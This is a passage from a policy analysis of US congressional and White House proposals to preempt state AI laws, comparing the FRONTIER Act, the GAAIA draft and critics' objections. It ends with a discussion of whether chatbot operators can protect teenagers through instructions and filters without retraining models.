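The result in the fourth row is odd because Section 9(b) covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports, but not an outright ban on releasing a dangerous model. Read literally, it would stop a state from asking a company to describe its defenses against biological misuse, but not from banning the release of a model without them. It might also let a state require developers to follow a safety plan, as long as the state did not make them publish it or have someone else check it.

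The sponsors may not have intended this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". But the list omits a function in section 8, which lets the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company facing a state ban could argue that the ban obstructs this federal scheme, and a court could find implied preemption even though section 9(b) doesn't mention such bans.

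The word "new" is ambiguous too. It more likely means additional to the federal duties, because Trahan's office lists the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets in its summary. In that case a state might still be able to copy a federal requirement into its own law, or set its own penalty for breaking one. If "new" instead means later than the federal statute, those three laws might survive.

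### What the FRONTIER Act saves

Section 9(c) has four savings clauses. States would keep generally applicable laws that do not "target" AI developers, laws on how deployers and users employ AI systems, laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI, and rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI. The clause on minors mentions age verification, parental controls, and content that is sexually explicit or promotes self-harm.

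The clause on deployers and users protects a state law only if the law imposes no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". Suppose a state's hiring law required both employers and model developers to test for racial bias. The duty on developers would put the law outside this savings clause, at least in part. That alone wouldn't preempt the law, because Section 9(b) reaches only the three subject areas, and racial bias in hiring isn't one of them. But a company could still cite the condition as evidence that Congress meant to keep states away from model development more generally, and a clearer bill would rule that argument out.

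The FRONTIER Act adds to the problem by defining "deploy" as making a frontier model available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Most people would call that a release, and the company that trained the model usually does it. The savings clause leaves deployment to the states but reserves the developer's duties on release, even though the bill's definition makes deployment and release nearly the same act. The bill doesn't define "deployers" in section 9, which presumably means those who use an AI system or offer it to the public, as in many state laws.

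The bill also doesn't clearly define an AI model. It takes the term's meaning from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That act, as Congress passed it, defines artificial intelligence as a kind of "machine-based system" but doesn't separately define an AI model. If a court used the definition of AI as the definition of a model, the bill would no longer distinguish models from systems.

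The bill does give a broad definition of "artificial intelligence developer". It includes anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, whether for internal use or for others, unless they are solely a deployer. In the hiring example, the second company would be a developer if it fine-tuned the weights. The employer would normally be only a deployer, though it might become a developer if it bought the model outright.

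Section 9 omits GAAIA's express exemption for common-law remedies. Most injury suits would probably survive anyway, because negligence and product liability are generally applicable law. But section 9(b) covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", which is broader than the wording in the boat statute, and a developer could argue that a jury's verdict counts as a requirement. Restoring the June exemption would remove most of the doubt.

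Another part of the bill does displace state injury law, without mentioning preemption. Section 5 protects licensed verifiers from nearly all suits over catastrophic harm from a model they have assessed. Victims could sue a verifier only under federal law, only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, not just carelessness. GAAIA had a similar immunity. The immunity seems at odds with Bullock's worry that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them, since the threat of a lawsuit is one reason for an auditor to be strict. But few firms might take the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them.

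The sponsors also dropped GAAIA's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the new bill, considers those protections the best-thought-out part of the June draft, because they covered the whole industry, employees could not waive them, and they did not expire. It points out that the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially but would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. The narrower preemption clause partly makes up for this loss. Retaliation against employees isn't one of the three subject areas, so states could keep or pass their own protections, but the bill would not protect employees in states that have none.

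Finally, section 9 has no expiry date. GAAIA would have stopped states from regulating a much larger range of activity, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act would restrict them on fewer subjects, but until Congress amended or repealed it. The FRONTIER Act is clearly better for a state that mainly wants to regulate bias or training data, but it may well be worse for one that wants to write its own rules on catastrophic risk.

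### The November revision

On November 19, 2026, Trahan's office issued a section-by-section summary of a revised bill, which would reportedly let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal rules. If that applies to all three subject areas, the federal rules would become a minimum, and California could require a fuller safety report than Congress did or make companies report incidents sooner.

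This would return to the states much of what section 9(b) took from them. It would also make the bill less appealing to companies that want a single national standard, because they would know the minimum required everywhere but would still have to check whether each state required more.

Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents. A state law that allowed 15 days but covered a wider range of incidents would be more lenient in one respect and stricter in another, so a court might have to compare the two laws provision by provision. A bill could avoid some of this comparison by letting states add duties but not relax federal ones.

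### Who would face neither set of rules

The federal duties and the preemption of state rules apply to different sets of companies, and in GAAIA the difference is very large. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (the calculations a computer performs during training). Its preemption clause covers the development of any model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers, one of several changes from the state laws it drew on.

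A startup that trains its own modest model would thus be free of the federal frontier duties and, for three years, of state laws aimed at model development. So would a university or a company that fine-tunes a small model for hospitals. They would still face laws on how people use their models, and generally applicable laws and lawsuits.

Trahan's office presents some of this as deliberate. It objects that California's training-data law applies to companies of every size, and says GAAIA would concentrate transparency duties on frontier developers and spare startups and open-source developers. Limiting the duties this way makes sense if models below the threshold are unlikely to do serious harm.

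Recent evidence makes that assumption doubtful. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders have typically overestimated the computation used to train Claude models.

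Anthropic could still have duties under the FRONTIER Act, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But many of the duties apply model by model. The safety plan must cover "each frontier model", and the company has to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The bill's count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic counts the same way, most of its 2026 models would not be frontier models, and the company could have a safety plan and an auditor that did not cover them.

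For three years, GAAIA would have barred states from filling this gap with laws on model development. Trahan's office says the Commerce Department could have updated key definitions by regulation, which might have let it extend the bill to such models. The FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary for AI security less freedom. The under secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, but may only raise them. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

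Whether states could fill the gap under the FRONTIER Act depends on how the bill defines "catastrophic risk". Section 9 refers to "an AI model" and "a developer", which suggests that it covers models of any size. But two of its three subject areas concern "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks that come from a frontier developer's work on a frontier model. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can't pose a catastrophic risk in this sense, however dangerous it is. A state could therefore argue that it may still require safety plans and audits for such models.

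A developer would reply that the bill uses "frontier model" elsewhere, so Congress must have meant something different by "AI model" in section 9. The state seems to have the better argument because the bill expressly defines catastrophic risk, but neither side could be confident. Replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" in section 9 would settle the dispute.

The subject area on incident reports is broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no general requirement that the harm be catastrophic. If a state required developers to report when a chatbot encouraged an adult to commit suicide, section 9(b) might bar the rule even for models below the threshold, whose developers would have no federal duty to report. The savings clause for minors would not apply, because the victim would be an adult. But the heading of this subject area, "Frontier AI Incident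 Reporting", supports a narrower reading.

The FRONTIER Act leaves another gap among companies that do train frontier models. It divides them into tiers according to their revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model.
- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor each year, and report regularly on risks from models it uses internally. It has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
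- A very large frontier developer must also hire a licensed verifier. It has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

A company has to meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory might raise $8 billion from investors, spend most of it training a frontier model, and use that model only for its own research, with nothing to sell. Because its revenue would be below $50 million, it would need no safety plan or auditor. Because it hadn't released the model, it would owe no transparency report. It would still have to report incidents, and the commerce secretary could suspend its work in an emergency. But section 9(b) would stop a state from requiring it to publish a safety plan or undergo an audit, since the model would be large enough for its dangers to count as catastrophic risks.

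The higher thresholds also reduce the role of licensed verifiers. GAAIA would have required one for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, but under the FRONTIER Act a developer with $2 billion in revenue would need only an annual audit. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan, while a verifier would judge whether the plan adequately controlled the risks. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass the audit by following it, and a state could not require review by a verifier.

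Congress could easily close some of these gaps by limiting preemption to companies that owe the corresponding federal duty. California could then require an audit of the laboratory with no revenue, because no federal audit requirement would apply to it. Companies would lose some uniformity, but only where no federal rule applied to them. The November revision might have a similar effect if a state law counted as "more protective" wherever federal law required nothing.

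### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither House text had become law by early December. GAAIA was still a discussion draft. In early September, LegiScan listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to the two committees. The sponsors were rewriting the bill in the fall.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on their draft. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If it overrode state laws on AI use as well as development, it would be closer to the 2025 moratorium than to the House bills, though it would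 also add substantial federal rules.

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Trahan would be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Democrats would choose the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, opposed the 2025 moratorium.

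Democratic control makes broad preemption less likely, but Democrats could not pass a law alone. A bill would still need enough Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and President Trump's signature. The November revision moves toward what many Democrats want, while the White House's March framework is closer to GAAIA.

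## Objections that states would lose too much, or keep too much

Most published objections to the development-use split concern GAAIA, the broader of the two House texts. Advocacy groups, unions and many state legislators think it would take away laws that people need, including some that its sponsors meant to leave alone. But the White House has asked Congress for more preemption than GAAIA offers, and free-market groups want a single national rule.

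### Harms that start in training

*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the most detailed case that states would lose too much. ARI, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, grants that dividing development from deployment has "some intuitive appeal" but argues that the division fails in practice.

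ARI argues that if states can't regulate model development, they can't require a biased or dangerous model to be repaired, because only its developer can repair it. The developer controls the model's data, fine-tuning and safety techniques. According to ARI, a company that only offers the model through an app has no access to the training data or the weights.

ARI applies this reasoning to many kinds of laws. If a hiring model underrates women, a filter on the finished product won't correct its ratings. If a state wants chatbots that can't encourage suicide, developers have to train them differently. To stop a model from imitating a singer, the developer must either train it not to or remove her recordings from the data. Laws on catastrophic risk have to bind developers too, because only they know what their safety tests found.

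Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders, extends the argument to almost any rule about how an AI product must behave. The letter argues that if a state forbids AI from helping a user build a biological weapon, "the only road to compliance runs straight through development". It has over 130 signatories, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). They include large unions, consumer groups and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology.

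ARI's "only" is too strong if companies can control their products well enough with filters and instructions, because a state could then get what it wants without requiring changes to the model. ARI also understates what deployers can do, since some of them fine-tune the models they use.

GAAIA's wording also gives states some protection. The draft, as Bullock quotes it, defines "development" as what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", including setting the goals of training, changing the weights, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. A state law against offering chatbots that encourage self-harm regulates later conduct, even if a company has to retrain its model to comply. Retraining a model already on the market also seems to fall outside the definition, though a developer might argue that each new version is a separate model awaiting deployment. ARI's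 fears will come true only if courts look past a law's wording to its effects, which Bullock thinks they would often do.

One of ARI's better points is that a state barred from making developers fix a hiring model could still forbid employers to use AI in hiring at all, because that is plainly a rule on use. ARI calls such a ban "a blunt, unlikely intervention". The split could therefore leave a legislature to choose between banning a product and putting up with its faults, which would not help the companies that want lighter regulation.

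The FRONTIER Act meets many of these objections because it would preempt state rules in only three subject areas, which do not include discrimination, wages or artists' likenesses. ARI's objection on catastrophic risk remains, because the bill was written to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Who holds the evidence

ARI also worries that it would be hard to prove a model had caused harm. Developers can't fully explain why their models produce particular answers, so the record of how a company trained a model is often the only evidence of what went wrong. Intent to discriminate is nearly impossible to prove, because few companies set out to build a model that discriminates. ARI claims that the only evidence of unequal treatment by race, gender or disability is in records that developers control.

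That goes too far, because the employer in the hiring example knows who applied and whom the tool ranked highly, and can compare the results for different groups. Some civil rights laws also forbid practices with unjustified unequal effects, whatever the employer intended.

The employer usually can't find out what caused the bias. It might come from the past hiring decisions the second company used to fine-tune the model, or from the first company's original training data. A state needs to know which if it wants to hold the right company responsible. GAAIA would preserve lawsuits, and a court can order a company to hand over its documents, but the company may not have kept records of its training data. GAAIA would probably preempt a state law requiring every developer to keep them. This argument is narrower than ARI's but harder to answer.

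### Laws that states might stop enforcing

The Demand Progress letter warns that preemption could weaken state laws even if courts eventually upheld them. AI companies would argue that nearly any state AI law regulates development, and according to the letter, an attorney general with a limited budget would hesitate to spend years fighting them in court.

Its example is AB 1064, a California bill that would have restricted chatbots posing certain risks to children. The bill regulated the deployment and operation of chatbots, but a post on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that companies would have to change how they trained and tested their underlying models. A company could make the same argument in court to show that GAAIA's preemption clause covers a law like AB 1064.

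Colorado's experience suggests that a state can give way quickly even without a federal preemption statute. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the state's AI law. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement entirely. This is only one case, though, and Colorado's legislators were ready to replace the law anyway.

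Some of the laws that the letter describes as at risk are probably safer than it suggests. Before a self-driving car may operate in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas or Kentucky, it must be able to obey traffic laws and to stop safely if its system fails. These are conditions for putting a car on the road, so GAAIA's exemption for deployment and use should cover them. A manufacturer could still argue that only training can teach a car to handle the railroad crossings that Arkansas law mentions. The argument might well fail, but the state would have to pay lawyers to defeat it.

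State legislators also worry about litigation. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026) describes a letter from legislators in 42 states. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, organized it with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the legislators predict that the technology industry will "weaponize" the clause against laws that the clause's sponsors never meant to affect.

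The legislators also list laws they think the clause would cover as written, including rules against training models on copyrighted works or child abuse material. GAAIA would leave some of these laws in place. A state's general ban on possessing child abuse material would still apply to a company that had such material in its training data, but a law aimed specifically at AI training might be preempted. GAAIA has a federal framework for catastrophic risk, so the legislators are wrong to say that it has none to replace the state rules it removes. It does not have one for copyright, discrimination or privacy.

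Congress could reduce the threat of litigation by telling courts how to resolve doubtful cases. According to Jung, Anthropic has argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Putting that rule in the statute would not prevent lawsuits, but it would make weak ones easier to dismiss.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected GAAIA on the day of its release. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), co-chairs Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer thanked the sponsors for their bipartisan effort but concluded that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The commission did not think the draft could serve as a basis for productive talks. Foushee later denounced any attempt to preempt the states,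 according to Jung.

A month earlier, labor groups had asked Congress for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". The signatories of their letter, Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), include the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The law would guarantee every worker some protection, including in states that have done nothing, and other states could add to it. The signatories fear that a fixed federal standard would soon be out of date.

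GAAIA did not offer that. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a large teachers' union and a flight attendants' union said "Hard no" to the draft and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Civil rights groups objected to what the draft left out. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who warned that faulty AI could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care, or even put them in prison.

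At the same press conference, the law professor Zephyr Teachout called the preemption clause illegitimate "as a democratic matter", because it would stop people from responding through their own legislatures as the technology changes. Frazier also appeals to self-government, but on behalf of Montanans who may have to use models shaped by California's laws. A federal law would give Montanans a say, through Congress, in the rules for model development, but it would also stop Californians from adopting a stricter rule, even if most of them wanted one.

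The House sponsors have since moved toward making the federal rules a minimum. If the November revision lets states keep more protective laws, as Trahan's office reportedly says, it would give these critics much of what they asked for on catastrophic risk, but it would not add the new federal worker protections that the unions want.

### Bullock's like-for-like trade

Bullock agrees with ARI that GAAIA would preempt too much, but he wants to keep most of the rest of the draft. He proposes "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress displaces only the state laws that it replaces with federal rules on the same subject. Under his proposal, GAAIA would displace state rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits for catastrophic risk, because it has federal rules on those subjects. It has no rules on chatbots for children, so states could keep theirs even if developers had to change how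 they train their models to comply.

Bullock had stated the principle in November 2025, before GAAIA existed. He imagined a federal bill that protected whistleblowers and made frontier developers disclose their safety practices. He wrote that such a bill could preempt just the matching sections of California's frontier law, but that it would make little sense for it to preempt state laws on self-driving cars, which it did nothing to replace.

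Bullock also expects that most AI safety groups, and some other opponents, would support the bill or at least stop fighting it if the sponsors made clear that the clause covered only the frontier laws and future laws like them. Under GAAIA as written, child-safety advocates would give up state laws that bind developers and get no child-safety provisions in return.

A like-for-like trade still requires someone to judge whether the federal rule is an adequate replacement. Bullock considers GAAIA's rules on audits and transparency stronger than the states', but he finds two weaknesses. If an outside auditor found a developer's safety measures inadequate, the developer might not have to act. The draft would also protect whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, and California's law already protects people who do that. An employee who warned the government about a serious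 danger that didn't involve a violation of law would have no new protection. Trahan's office has signaled that it may be willing to fix both problems.

The Demand Progress letter sets a higher standard, which few bills could meet. It calls for "far stronger protections" than the states have in every area that Congress would take over. Bullock's reply to the House commission applies here too. He asks what bill meets the moment if GAAIA does not. He thinks critics should either help improve the draft or write a serious alternative, because without a statute the executive branch will keep improvising, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5.

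He worries most that preemption would block laws that don't exist yet. He writes that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois were meant as a foundation for later ones. As models become more capable, he expects their dangers to grow and become harder to deny, making legislatures willing to pass laws that had no chance in 2026. GAAIA would stop states from enforcing any such law on model development from 2027 through 2029. That might turn out to be a greater loss than the few existing laws it would displace.

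Bullock fears that this would lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely, because Congress finds it much harder to pass AI laws than the states do. But the clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and a state legislature could even pass a law in 2028 that took effect when the clause ended. Still, three years is a long time in AI, and a state couldn't use such a law against a danger that appeared in the meantime.

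The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to a like-for-like trade, since its preemption clause lists subjects on which the bill sets federal duties. States would remain free to respond to most new problems outside those subjects. Bullock's worry about future laws is more serious on the subjects the bill covers, because the clause has no expiry date. If experts agreed by 2028 that annual audits were too infrequent, the bill as introduced would stop California from requiring monthly ones, and any change would have to come from Congress or a federal agency. The November revision might remove this problem by letting California's stricter rule stand.

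### What the White House would forbid beyond development

The White House framework of March 2026 would take considerably more power from the states than GAAIA would. Besides barring state rules on development, it would restrict state rules on use and protect developers from penalties for what other people do with their models. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) that the framework binds nobody until Congress acts on it.

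Under the restriction on use, states should not "unduly burden" any "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI". For example, an employer may rank résumés by hand without an audit. If a state requires an audit only when software does the ranking, the employer could argue that the state is burdening a lawful activity because it involves AI. The principle has some appeal, since a discriminatory decision harms an applicant whether a person or a program makes it, and a state shouldn't penalize a tool merely for being new.

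Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* replies that AI can change the activity itself. Companies may lawfully set their own prices, but a shared pricing program fed with competitors' private data can coordinate their prices faster than lawmakers anticipated when they wrote antitrust law. People may lawfully comfort one another, but a chatbot that simulates a therapist can make users dependent on it. In such cases a state may need a rule for AI that it doesn't need for people.

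The same article criticizes the phrase "unduly burden". The Pike test weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, whereas the framework refers to a burden on the use of AI and doesn't mention local benefits. A judge might interpret "unduly" to require some weighing of burdens against benefits, but Congress would do better to say so explicitly.

The White House would exempt generally applicable laws from preemption, including those that protect children. It is unclear whether a law on chatbots for children would qualify, since it protects children but singles out AI. A law requiring audits of hiring software raises a similar problem, because it serves the general purpose of preventing discrimination but applies only to software.

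Just Security also doubts that general laws are enough. AI companies tell legislatures that existing law covers AI, then argue in court that it doesn't apply to them. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that product liability law doesn't cover a chatbot because it is a service. They have also denied owing a duty of care to users who turn to a chatbot for therapy. If courts accept these arguments, a clause that saves general laws will save less than it seems to. GAAIA would have the same weakness, but to a lesser degree, because it also saves AI-specific laws on use.

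The protection for developers may be the part of the framework most valuable to them. States could not penalize developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If a criminal used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the state could prosecute the criminal but not the company that trained the model. Perault's comparison of AI to a hammer supports this rule. However, state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, and Just Security objects that the framework would override this for AI.

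The framework might also contradict itself here. It lets states enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers, and product liability law is one of these. Yet it may also forbid states from holding a developer liable under that law when a victim of fraud sues. The answer largely depends on whether "penalize" includes damages paid to a victim or only fines and criminal punishment. *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reads the framework broadly, as shielding developers from lawsuits.

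*White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, by the law firm Proskauer, explains that the White House proposal would limit state penalties on companies for other people's unlawful conduct. It distinguishes this from Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A law on how a company designs its own product might escape the proposed limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* gives the example of California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to have procedures for users in crisis. A company without such procedures breaks the law through its own conduct, whatever its users do.

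In return, the framework proposes few federal duties. AI services that children are likely to use would need age checks and features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would not create a new body to write rules for AI. GAAIA would require states to give up less and would add more federal regulation.

The White House justifies the ban on state development rules partly on foreign policy and national security grounds. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, likewise argue that Congress, not the states, must act to control a technology central to both. Just Security accepts that AI has these implications but sees them as reasons for Congress to regulate, not to stop the states. The national security argument also does little to support the framework's limits on use, since a state's rules for hiring software,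 for example, have no obvious effect on foreign policy.

### Where the burden falls

The best argument that states would keep too much is that the split would preempt the laws that matter least to small companies, which Congress may want to spare from fifty sets of rules. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. He also asked Congress to imagine someone in a dorm room or garage with an idea for a new AI application. That person would probably build on another company's model and mainly face rules on use, which both House texts leave to the states.

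The strictest states could also influence the rest of the country through rules on use. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* objects that, without a national framework, the states with the most onerous rules, mainly California and New York, would set policy for the country. Adapting a chatbot to each state costs a company less than training separate models, but the company may still prefer to follow California's rules everywhere. The objection to AB 1064 shows how a rule on use might even affect the model itself. ARI would accept that description of how the rule works, but it concludes that states must keep their power over development, while supporters of wider preemption conclude that Congress should take over much of the regulation of use.

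A count of bills is weak evidence of burden, however. Most bills never pass, and Bullock judged in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in force did not heavily burden developers or deployers. Hardly anyone wants to repeal some of the laws on use, such as bans on AI-generated child abuse imagery. To show that the split preempts the wrong laws, critics would need to measure what companies spend to comply with laws on development and with laws on use.

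In *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer also cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedents for Congress setting national policy for a new technology. Bullock argues that the Internet Tax Freedom Act offers little support for preempting a large and varied body of laws on AI use, because that act preempted a narrow kind of state law that Congress understood well.

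*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato assessment of Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, argues that a federal law would benefit consumers and industry only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute". The FRONTIER Act would meet that condition only in part. In their summary of the bill, its sponsors promise uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). But those standards cover catastrophic risk and leave most other subjects to the states.

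Republicans who supported the 2025 moratorium would give up a great deal. Obernolte, who was one of them, accepted a narrower preemption clause and new federal duties for developers to win Trahan's support. Bullock expected members of both parties to oppose GAAIA. Jung, who works at the free-market group TechFreedom, thinks compromise is necessary because the Justice Department can challenge state laws only one at a time. But he observes that GAAIA met resistance despite its concessions to the states, and says a patchwork "seems inevitable".

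The midterm elections left supporters of wider preemption in a weaker position in Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to push for heavy regulation, but notes that any bill must survive a possible veto by President Trump. He sees an opening for a light federal law that deals with the main concerns. The president can block a bill more easily than he can get one passed. If he and Congress can't agree, state laws on both development and use will stay in force, which is the outcome supporters of wider preemption most want to avoid.

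### What the two camps dispute

The camps disagree about several matters of fact:

- how often a company can prevent a harm with filters, instructions or other changes to a product, without retraining the model
- whether lawsuits and outside testing can reveal why a model caused harm if no state law makes developers keep records
- how much companies spend on complying with state rules on use, compared with rules on development
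- how soon new dangers will require new laws, and whether Congress would pass them in time

They also disagree about what the law would mean:

- whether a court would judge a state law by what its words regulate or by what it makes companies do
- whether a law that protects children or job applicants can count as generally applicable if it names AI
- whether protecting developers from penalties for other people's conduct would also block victims' claims that a model was badly designed
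- how closely a federal rule must match a state law before Congress can fairly be said to have replaced it

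## Where the model ends and the product begins

Suppose a state forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages them to harm themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a company can obey such a rule only by training its model differently, and Bullock thinks this could be true of some state laws on children's chatbots. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that a chatbot operator can comply without changing the model, through measures such as written instructions, filters, parental controls and human reviewers.

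Tests published since 2025 suggest that both sides overstate their case. A company that can't change a model's weights can still prevent many harmful replies, and it can often prevent more by switching to a safer model. But instructions and filters miss many of the less obvious signs that a teenager is in danger, and a model with further training can catch more of them. Whether a company can comply without training the model therefore depends largely on how strict the state's rule is.

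### Who can change what

Three kinds of company might offer the chatbot. A lab could run it on a model it trained. A startup could rent the lab's model over an API, without being able to see or change the weights. A third company could download a model whose weights another lab has published, fine-tune it on conversations written by counselors, and run it on its own servers.

The table shows what each company could change. The last column applies GAAIA's definitions, under which a model is its weights and only work done before deployment counts as development.

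| What a company might change | Lab | Startup renting a model | Company with downloaded weights | "Development" under GAAIA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data and training run | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | Yes | Only if the lab allows it | Yes | Yes before release, disputed afterward |
| The model's internal activity while it runs | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
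| Written instructions to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Filters on messages and replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Using one, no; training one, probably |
| Age checks, crisis banners and the rest of the interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review of conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A lab can combine all of these. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude with reinforcement learning and gives it a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before each conversation. It also runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with helplines. Other classifiers can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, but Common Sense Media tested the product with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude offered crisis resources and did not change its position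 when the testers pushed back.

Testing a model can count as development even if nobody changes its weights, because GAAIA's definition includes a developer's decision that a model is safe enough to deploy. A startup's tests of its finished chatbot probably wouldn't count, since the lab that developed the underlying model has already deployed it.

A state could require the startup to use a filter, since that is a rule about the product. But the filter is a classifier with its own weights, and GAAIA covers small models too. GAAIA might therefore preempt a state rule on how the startup trains the filter, even though the filter's only purpose is to make a finished product safer.

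### What written instructions can do

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of instructions alone. Clinicians wrote 106 situations that a teenager might bring to a chatbot, and the researchers varied how openly the teenager spoke and whether he or she accepted help. A language model then played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

In about half the conversations, the researchers added a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, refuse harmful requests, discourage emotional dependence and direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency help. Another language model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria.

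The added prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 percent to 24.9 percent. It worked best on behavior it explicitly discouraged. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, and those involving romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26 to 5 percent. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time, and their failure rate on self-harm stayed close to 75 percent.

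A chatbot could fail by missing a warning sign or not asking a necessary question, so the failures in three-quarters of those conversations weren't necessarily cases of encouraging self-harm. A rule against encouraging self-harm is less strict than the clinicians' standard and resembles the prohibitions that the prompt enforced fairly well. A rule requiring chatbots to recognize teenagers at risk would be much harder to meet with instructions.

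More detailed instructions might help. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots wrote before they replied. When the reasoning didn't mention a risk, 66 percent of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't include all the necessary steps, 58 percent failed. When it included every step, 14 percent failed. A startup could spell out those steps in its instructions, but the researchers didn't test this, and the risks mentioned in the reasoning may have been easier to handle.

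The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0 percent of the time without the added prompt, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6 percent of the time with it. A startup using a weak model might therefore gain more by switching models than by rewriting its instructions, without training anything itself. But a state rule that applied only to startups could still influence how labs train their models, because labs would want to sell startups models that made compliance easier.

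The exact failure rates are less reliable than the differences between prompts and models. No real teenagers took part, and the automated grader agreed only moderately with clinicians on whether a reply met the relevant criteria.

### What filters catch

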